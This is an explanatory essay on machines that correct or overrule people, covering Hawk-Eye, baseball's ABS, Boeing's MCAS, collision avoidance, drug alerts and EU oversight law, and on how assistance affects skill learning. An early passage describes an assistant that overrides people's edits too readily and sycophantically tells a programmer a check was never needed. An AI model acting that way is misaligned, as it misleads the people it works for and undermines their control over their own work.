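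For example, a model that always states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time has a score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and honestly states 50% confidence gets the same score. The model is right more often, but its overconfidence cancels that advantage on this measure. Several models in the test did worse than a comparable baseline of honest guessing. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Poor calibration isn't inevitable, though, since two models beat the human tester.

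A confident tone is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of those from a small Llama model. GPT-4o's error rate for these answers was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, so its strong wording should carry less weight in Mandarin than in English.

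Developers may be able to estimate a model's accuracy better from its internal signals than from the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two differ, and that adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signals made it considerably better calibrated. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

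Even a well-calibrated assistant has to decide how much an objection should change its estimate. Suppose a programmer deletes a check, and the assistant restores it because it puts the probability that the deletion was a mistake at 0.8. The programmer then objects. If programmers object to 90% of wrong overrides and 60% of right ones (illustrative figures), Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.73. The objection alone should make the assistant a little less sure, but it should still think the deletion was probably a mistake. If the programmer explains that another file now contains the check, the assistant can read that file, and finding the check there may lower the estimate almost to zero.

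An assistant that is both overconfident and sycophantic overrides people too readily when they are silent and gives in too readily when they object. These faults don't cancel out, because they affect different people. Those who miss a silent edit or don't like to argue are left with the assistant's wrong overrides, while those who object to everything keep their own errors. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is also the least likely to notice that the model was wrong to retract it.

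The assistant can let the programmer have the final say without agreeing with them. It can remove the check again and still warn that the program will probably fail. A sycophantic assistant would remove the check and assure the programmer that it was never needed, which would take away a reason to look in the other file.

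## What happened when machines could overrule officials, pilots, drivers and doctors

Since 2006, professional tennis players have been able to challenge an official's line call, and a machine called Hawk-Eye can reverse it. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed, and a screen in the stadium shows the result. Its makers put its average error at 3.6 mm. Officials make each call without seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so it can influence that call only because they know they might be publicly overruled.

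### How the threat of reversal changed line calls

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) measured how the threat of reversal affected tennis officials' calls. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could judge officials by the same standard with and without that threat. They compared 109 men's singles matches played without challenges with 589 played with them. Where the records didn't give the original call, they inferred it from the play that followed. For example, if a ball landed out but the rally continued for at least three more strokes, the officials must have treated it as in.

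When their calls were subject to review, officials called more of the closest balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in was about 25% without review and 8.6 percentage points higher with it. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower with review. That drop alone could be due to chance, but wrong "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points for balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, and the contrast between the two sides of the line was statistically significant.

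The likely reason is that officials have more trouble when Hawk-Eye shows that a ball they called out was in. Their call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that judgment. There is normally no such judgment to make when a ball called in was actually out, because the challenger wins the point. An official who wants to avoid a dispute therefore has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

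Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a reversal, they shifted their later close calls away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had exposed. Each additional reversal of an "out" call shifted later calls 8.9 points more than each reversal of an "in" call. Embarrassment or learning may also have contributed, and the data can't separate these causes.

Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier, so some other change over those years could have contributed. A senior official told the researchers that umpires' training and instructions had not changed substantially. But when the researchers used only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the contrast shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

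The table shows the unadjusted number of mistakes per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, before any reversal | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after reversals | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Hawk-Eye's reversals corrected about 3.5 mistakes per 100 calls, and officials' initial calls contained about 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 under review. After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues estimated that the officials' initial error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They therefore found no sign that officials took less care overall because a machine could catch their mistakes. But on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate was 7.3 percentage points higher under review.

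Most mistakes stood, because Hawk-Eye could correct only the calls that players challenged. It reversed 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and 22% of the mistaken "out" calls. Applying those rates to the officials' old calls predicts 10.2 remaining mistakes per 100, including 3.7 mistaken "in" calls. The actual figures were 9.0 and 4.1. If a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the officials' adjustment would have made Hawk-Eye less valuable than predicted, even though fewer mistakes remained.

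The threshold for overriding a person is set as if their errors were fixed, but tennis officials' errors seem to have depended partly on how unpleasant each kind of reversal was. Similarly, if a lane-keeping assistant turned the wheel whenever the car crossed the centre line, some drivers might learn to stay inside the line and pass cyclists too closely.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) then decides. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

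In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to 24 August. ABS overturned 4,525 (53.6%). Players challenged only about four calls a game and chose ones they doubted, so the overturn rate doesn't mean that umpires were wrong half the time. Many calls that ABS would have overturned also went unchallenged.

Some players were much better than others at choosing which calls to challenge. Over the season, the automated ball-strike system (ABS) overturned 54% of challenged calls, and catchers succeeded far more often than batters (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). By one calculation, overturned calls gave the Cincinnati Reds a net gain of 16.8 runs and Cleveland a net loss of 13.4. So even a machine that applies the same standard to every pitch can help some teams more than others when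 people decide which calls it reviews.

Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 to see how umpires responded. They measured where umpires place the edge of the strike zone separately from how sharply their calls change from strikes to balls there. The edge moves inwards if umpires stop calling strikes on pitches an inch outside, and it becomes sharper if they call similar pitches more consistently. In 2026, the edge moved inwards by more than expected from the earlier trend, but its sharpness stayed close to the trend.

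That movement mainly reduced wrong strike calls. Umpires called strikes on 25.0% of fastballs just outside the zone in 2026, down from 41.9% in 2015 to 2025. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of fastballs just inside the zone in both periods. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrong ball calls on pitches inside the zone rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Umpires also treated players more equally. Batters with several All-Star selections had generally received a smaller strike zone before 2026, and that advantage narrowed.

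The threat of reversal may not have caused all of this, because the definition of the strike zone changed at the same time. The traditional rulebook zone is three-dimensional and depends on the batter's stance, while ABS uses a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same rectangle and adjusted for the earlier definitions, but every umpire got the new zone and the challenge system together.

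*Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of how the league developed ABS, also found that trial versions of the system enforced a strike zone different from the rulebook's. Some calls are therefore wrong only by the machine's standard. The league kept human umpires partly to preserve the tactics of contesting their calls. Many fans seem to agree, with 47% preferring challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

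After ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called more strikes near that edge of the zone for the rest of the game than after a challenge that upheld the call. The evidence was too uncertain to establish whether umpires called fewer strikes after ABS changed a strike to a ball. Neither kind of reversal had a detectable effect at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates can't rule out a small one that lasts. Almog and colleagues cite another study of the 2026 season, by Michopoulos and others, which found that lopsided pressure from challenges can shift umpires' calls within a game.

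### Two systems that take the controls of an aircraft

Tennis and baseball stop for a review, but a pilot has to deal with an override while flying. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it.

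On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS, an automatic flight control function, pushed the nose down and the crew used switches on the control wheel to bring it back up. The switches cancelled only the current command, and MCAS acted again if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilots released them. In the last six minutes, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew didn't fully counter the last few commands, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

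A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, despite the same fault. After several unexpected nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand.

In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also appear to have used the cutout switches after a sensor fault. By then, MCAS had left the aircraft nose-heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight recorder showed that the electric controls were working again about 32 seconds before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

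All three crews had a manual override and used it in some form. Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it immediately and follow the memorised procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, without reproducing the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The real fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews had faced several alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the US aviation regulator had assumed.

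MCAS also took no account of the pilots' resistance. Each time the crew brought the nose back up, it became less likely that the nose needed to go down, just as a driver's firm grip on the wheel suggests that a swerve is deliberate. The disagreement between the two sensors also made it less likely. When an override returns every five seconds, the person it interrupts has to keep correcting the faulty machine.

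The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a much better record, although it takes over the aircraft completely. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives its three main requirements in order of priority:

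1. Do no harm. If the system can't verify its sensor readings, for example, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The designers ranked preventing crashes last, even though the system was built for that purpose, because pilots who experience frequent unnecessary pull-ups will turn it off, and then it can't save anyone. A sudden pull-up can also distract or disorient them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding unnecessary activations above recovering the aircraft. In terms of the earlier threshold, the designers gave W a high value because one wrong override could prevent every later rescue.

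The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had no such accidents for more than eight years after the system was installed. These figures come from organisations that develop such systems, and some of the pilots might have recovered without help. Others had probably lost consciousness under high acceleration, one of the causes the system addresses, and a warning would not have helped them.

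Auto GCAS also has an easier task. Pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground, and a fighter can climb steeply enough for the system to wait until almost the last moment. Transport aircraft climb less well but can turn more tightly, so a version for them must choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. MCAS acted during an ordinary climb, when a wrong nose-down command could itself cause a crash. When sensor readings are doubtful, Auto GCAS defers to the pilot, whereas the original MCAS acted on whichever sensor read high.

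### Automatic braking and speed assistance

Automatic emergency braking allows a rare comparison between warning a person and acting for them. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in the United States for cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead, and cars that could also brake had 50% fewer. Drivers weren't randomly assigned to cars, so part of the benefit may come from careful drivers being more likely to buy cars with these systems, but that is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two systems.

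An automatic braking system can also wrongly override a driver by braking for no reason, which can cause a crash with the car behind. In 2022, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Many of those drivers were using cruise control, so the complaints don't concern emergency braking alone. They also aren't a reliable measure of how often unexpected braking happens, because most drivers who experience a brief false activation never report it.

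The international standard for emergency braking, UN Regulation No. 152, requires that drivers be able to interrupt it with a deliberate action that shows they are aware of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or switching on the indicator. The indicator is evidence of the driver's intent, as in the earlier example, where it made a deliberate pass much more likely than a drift. It also lets a driver who is passing the cyclist cancel a wrong override without overpowering the car.

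EU rules leave drivers even more freedom with intelligent speed assistance, which has been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024. The car detects the speed limit from cameras, maps or both. If the driver exceeds it, the car can warn them, push back against the accelerator pedal or reduce engine power. Drivers can press through the resistance or switch the system off, but it must come back on each time the car starts. The system must let drivers exceed the limit, so they can ignore a misread sign or accelerate out of danger.

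*What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?* (Lai and Carsten, 2012) reports that British drivers sped less when they used a speed limiter they could override. But they tended to override it on the roads where they most needed it, and the drivers who stood to gain most from it were among the most likely to do so. An assistant that every driver can easily override will correct inattentive drivers more reliably than those who speed on purpose.

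### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Hospitals have tested a much firmer override. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taken together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding.

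For 57.2% of the 194 blocked orders, clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 orders under usual practice. But the trial ended early because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others.

The difference of almost 44 percentage points amounts to about 85 extra abandoned orders, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Stopping the trial may still have been right. An abandoned order doesn't necessarily mean a bleed was avoided, because most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious one, while a patient with a dangerous infection or a blood clot can deteriorate quickly without treatment.

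The block on the drug combination couldn't fully account for how urgently each patient needed the drugs. A warning leaves that judgement to the doctor, but most doctors under usual practice reordered the drug. A better design might block routine orders but let the doctor quickly confirm an urgent one. That would still slow treatment slightly, and doctors in a hurry might learn to mark every order urgent.

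### Whether people use the power to override

A manual override helps only if people recognise when to use it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that gave advice on recordings of heart sounds but left the final decision to the person. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then reduced its accuracy with each set of ten recordings. It was right 90% of the time in the first set, 60% in the second and 50% in the third, and it was always wrong in the last.

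Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten, when the AI was always wrong. Each case had only two possible answers, so participants overrode the AI in the 58% of those cases they got right. In the other 42%, they followed its advice or independently made the same mistake. The researchers also recorded some participants' unaided answers, and those participants did worse with the failing AI than without it.

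Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This didn't help, although many designers recommend it because it makes people think about the case first. In the last ten cases, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment. They lost accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones, even though they were free to keep their first answers.

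Only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Those who answered first also grew less confident in their own answers, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

A gradual decline to complete failure is unusual, and hospital staff would normally have more information about the patient. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They meant this as an extra clue that the system was faulty, but it may have lowered accuracy by confusing people. The trial is still troubling for anyone who relies on the person doing a task to catch an assistant's mistakes, because these participants could replay each recording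 as often as they liked, while a driver has perhaps a second to decide whether the steering wheel is turning the wrong way.

### The legal right to override

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises hospitals to appoint qualified staff with the authority and technical means to change or deactivate a system.

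Software that classifies heart sounds is easy to stop safely, because the doctor can close it and carry on. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, disconnecting the motor stopped the automatic movements but left the aircraft nose-heavy. If an assistant moves equipment, its stop button also has to deal with the position the equipment is left in.

Article 14 does not apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars and civil aircraft mostly remain under their own safety rules, and the Act excludes military systems. Article 14 is therefore at best a model for the rules that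 govern most machines that physically take control from a person.

A legal power may also be of little practical use. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue, according to Duke Health's *Comment*, that clinicians need four things to oversee medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The participants in the heart-sound trial had the last three but didn't know that the AI was failing. The 737 MAX crews had the authority and the switches to intervene, but they had little time and had to interpret several alarms.

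Article 14 also gives these powers to whoever oversees the system, who may not be the person it overrides. If a hospital gave the stop button to a supervisor, a doctor whose urgent prescription the software had blocked would have to find that supervisor before treating the patient.

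## How being corrected affects skill

A stop button is useful only to someone who can do the task without the assistant. A lane-keeping assistant that corrects every drift could leave drivers less able to take over. A learner might never learn to keep a car in its lane, an experienced driver might lose the skill, and another driver might keep the skill but stop using it because the car will correct any drift. All three would drive badly when the assistant first turns off, but the learner needs lessons, the experienced driver needs practice, and the driver who has stopped trying may only need to know that the assistant is off.

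*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for cases where someone loses a skill because they no longer practise it. By that definition, a study can show deskilling only if it includes a measure of people's skill before they had the assistant.

### The guidance hypothesis

The "guidance hypothesis", proposed by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter in 1984 and developed by Winstein and Schmidt in 1990, is a psychological theory of how correction could prevent people from learning movements. According to the theory, frequent correction improves practice because it brings each attempt closer to the target, but learners come to depend on it and stop detecting and fixing errors themselves. A driver without an assistant learns to notice a drift from how the road ahead shifts in the windscreen, and learns by trial how far to turn the wheel. If an assistant always turns the wheel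 first, the driver has little reason to watch for the shift and never has to judge the turn.

The theory therefore predicts that people who get the most help will do best during practice and worst afterwards. To test this, researchers take the help away and have people repeat the task after a delay (a retention test) or try a different version of it (a transfer test).

In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994), people practised moving to a target. Some received physical guidance to the target, while others were told the results of their movements. Within each group, some got this help often and others got it less and less often as practice went on. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst performance on the retention test. On the transfer test, people who had received frequent help of either kind were the least accurate.

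Later evidence for giving learners less frequent feedback is much weaker than textbooks suggest. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers covering 2,228 people. They found no significant benefit from less frequent feedback at any point, and no evidence that its effect changed between practice and later tests. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an unfamiliar arm movement remembered it better when they heard sound feedback on every attempt than on half of them. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) had already listed several studies in which constant feedback did no harm, including the first experiment in Winstein and Schmidt's 1990 paper.

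These results don't rule out a small effect. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* estimated that less frequent feedback improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations immediately after practice and by 0.21 after a delay, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). An experiment would need about 350 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, but the 37 studies in that analysis averaged 31 people each.

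Most of this research is about feedback people receive after they make a movement. A steering wheel that turns by itself can also correct the error before the driver notices it.

### When physical guidance helps

In *A robotic wheelchair trainer* (2010), Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer cite ten studies in which physically guiding people's movements failed to help them learn, or made learning worse. They still built a wheelchair that guides a child's hand, because teaching a disabled child to drive one normally takes many hours of a therapist's time. A camera tracks a black line on the floor, and when the child steers away from it, motors in the joystick push the child's hand back towards the right position. The larger the error, the harder they push.

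One study randomly assigned 22 children without disabilities, with an average age of six and a half, to drive with or without guidance. Each child spent ten minutes chasing a small robot round a 19-metre course. The guided children drove unaided for the first 50 seconds, then with guidance that steadily weakened, then unaided again for the last 100 seconds. Their steering improved significantly more than that of the unguided children. An eight-year-old girl with cerebral palsy improved even more, although one child's result is weak evidence about other children.

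The final test came straight after training, so it could not show whether the benefit lasted. But in a separate simulator experiment, adults aged 18 to 30 who had trained with guidance adjusted to their errors still steered better a week later than those who had trained without it.

Guidance may have helped partly because steering depends on timing. A wheelchair driver has to begin a turn before the line bends, and the joystick showed the children when. The children could also still make mistakes, because the joystick pushed their hands without forcing them. Beginners seem to gain the most from this kind of help. In *Bayesian Estimation of Potential Performance Improvement Elicited by Robot-Guided Training*, people with low initial skill improved in both position and timing, while skilled people hardly changed. *Haptic feedback in violin education as a case study* reviews other research and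 reports that the benefits often disappear in simple tasks and among people who are already proficient.

A device can also enlarge people's errors instead of reducing them. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, people who practised tracing a curve with their errors enlarged were later more accurate than people who practised with their errors reduced. But they were no more accurate than people who practised with neither, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer enlarged errors to ordinary practice.

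An ordinary lane-keeping assistant has few of the features that helped the children. Most of its users already know how to steer, and its corrections are as strong after five years as on the first day.

### Practice for the moment of takeover

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a problem that does not depend on the guidance hypothesis. Designers automate most of a job and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then gets little practice at the automated work, but still has to take over when the machine can't handle a situation, which is often when the work is hardest. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a machine that seldom fails, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than they did before automation.

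A lane-keeping assistant takes away less practice than an autopilot because the driver still steers, but the driver gets less practice at correcting drifts. Suppose a driver drifts 200 times a year and the assistant corrects 190 of them before the driver does. When snow covers the lane markings and the assistant switches itself off, the driver has to correct every drift on a slippery road after a year with one-twentieth of the usual practice.

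Some evidence from aviation suggests that people lose certain skills sooner than others. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research by Casner and others in 2014 found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The Boeing 737 MAX crews needed those abilities when several alarms went off at once, although the accident reports don't show that a loss of skill caused the crashes.

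Automation can also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes Beane's research on surgical robots, which let the expert at the console control the whole operation. Surgeons needed less help from trainees, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

### Failing to learn

The best evidence on AI models concerns people who fail to learn something new. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During math practice, one group used GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only its usual resources, such as textbooks.

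*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students scored 48% higher in practice with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, which all the students took without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of this loss, but its users' advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

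PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students often used GPT Base to get answers and copied down flawed ones without understanding them. They also overestimated how much they had learned. Students who do this are unlikely to ask for less help, so letting learners choose how much help they get may not solve the problem.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 people to complete two programming tasks with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The participants had programming experience, but none had used Trio, the library (a collection of ready-made code) used in the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

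The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). The group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an exploratory comparison of question types, the gap was largest for debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. This explanation is close to the mechanism in the guidance hypothesis.

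The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
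| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those keenest to learn may have asked more questions. The experiment doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, a conclusion that some readers drew and that Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The difference in speed could have been due to chance, and the quiz measured knowledge of one library after about half an hour's work, which people had been told to finish as fast as they could.

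Longer studies have found mixed effects. Yao summarises a three-month randomized experiment that Autor and others ran with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did either very well or very badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

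*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The study was not randomized, so other differences between students who did and didn't adopt AI may explain part of these changes.

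Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so relied on signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. The study found no significant association among users who had reached those contests. This may be because the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had already excluded people who used it in place of practice.

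Machines can also make people more skilled. According to Yao, players who trained with chess computers gained about 11 rating points a year, though the very best gained nothing. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find every move. The call-centre workers probably saw many good replies and remembered some.

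### Losing a skill or leaving it unused

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested whether experienced doctors became worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after their hospitals introduced AI that helps to spot them. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

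The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may have missed more. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the result contested and notes that an earlier randomized trial of the same type of AI found no improvement in detection. That complicates the idea that doctors came to rely on the AI, but doctors can come to rely on an assistant because they trust it, whether or not it helps.

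Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less carefully out of habit after working with AI. Researchers could find out by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations and telling them that no AI was checking. The doctors still had the skill if their detection rate recovered at once, but had probably lost some of it if recovery took weeks of practice.

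The heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues comes closer to separating the loss of a skill from the failure to use it, because the participants who abandoned their own correct answers for the AI's still had the skill. Experiments by Liu and others, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, found that after brief AI help, people persisted less and did worse as soon as they had to work without it. This may also reflect reduced effort, since a few minutes of help can hardly erase an ability. Over time, though, leaving a skill unused can prevent further learning. Yao cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

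Baseball is a rare case where we can separate skill from the way people use it. Lee and colleagues tracked the sharpness of the strike zone's edge, which is a reasonable measure of how well an umpire can tell a strike from a ball. It stayed close to its earlier trend, so there was no clear sign that machine review had made umpires better or worse at judging pitches.

American umpires still call every pitch, so they have as much practice as ever. South Korea's league automated all its ball and strike calls in 2024, which took that practice away. Measuring how well its umpires can still call pitches would test Bainbridge's argument more directly.

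The umpires are also the only people in these recent studies whom a machine could overrule. The students and programmers asked for help, and the doctors could ignore the AI's suggestions. An override might damage skill more than optional help does, because the person can't choose to work the problem out alone, or less, because the person acts first and the correction may show them what was wrong. The evidence on physical correction mostly covers short periods. Muscle stimulation made people's unaided reactions slightly faster minutes later, and the racing study tested drivers without help after only ten minutes with a filter.

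### Giving less help as people improve

An assistant that corrects only large errors can prevent a crash while still letting a learner practise noticing and fixing small ones. *Haptic guidance for enhancing human motor learning*, a thesis on the wheelchair trainer and related devices, found that guidance worked better when people received it only as needed. The racing filter that waits until the last moment leaves drivers more errors to fix themselves than the one that steps in early. A designer may therefore have to choose between a filter that feels comfortable and one that gives drivers more practice.

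The assistant can also fade its help, giving less as training goes on. The wheelchair trainer multiplied the joystick's stiffness by 0.9976 at each update, so after seven and a half minutes of guidance the joystick pushed with about a fifth of its original force for the same error. Because this schedule depended on time, it would have weakened the help even for a child making no progress.

A simple alternative ties the help to the learner's errors. Let G be the strength of the assistance, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let e be the size of the learner's typical error in a short unassisted test, also from 0 to 1. After each lesson, the assistant sets

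new G = 0.7 × old G + 0.3 × e.

The table follows a learner driver who starts with G at 0.8. All the numbers, including the weights in the rule, are illustrative.

| Lesson | Error in the unassisted test (e) | Assistance in the next lesson (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 5 (first drive in rain) | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The help weakens as the driver improves and strengthens slightly after the bad lesson in the rain. If the driver stopped making errors, the assistance would halve about every two lessons. If the error stayed at 0.4, G would also settle at 0.4, so a driver who had stopped improving would still get some help.

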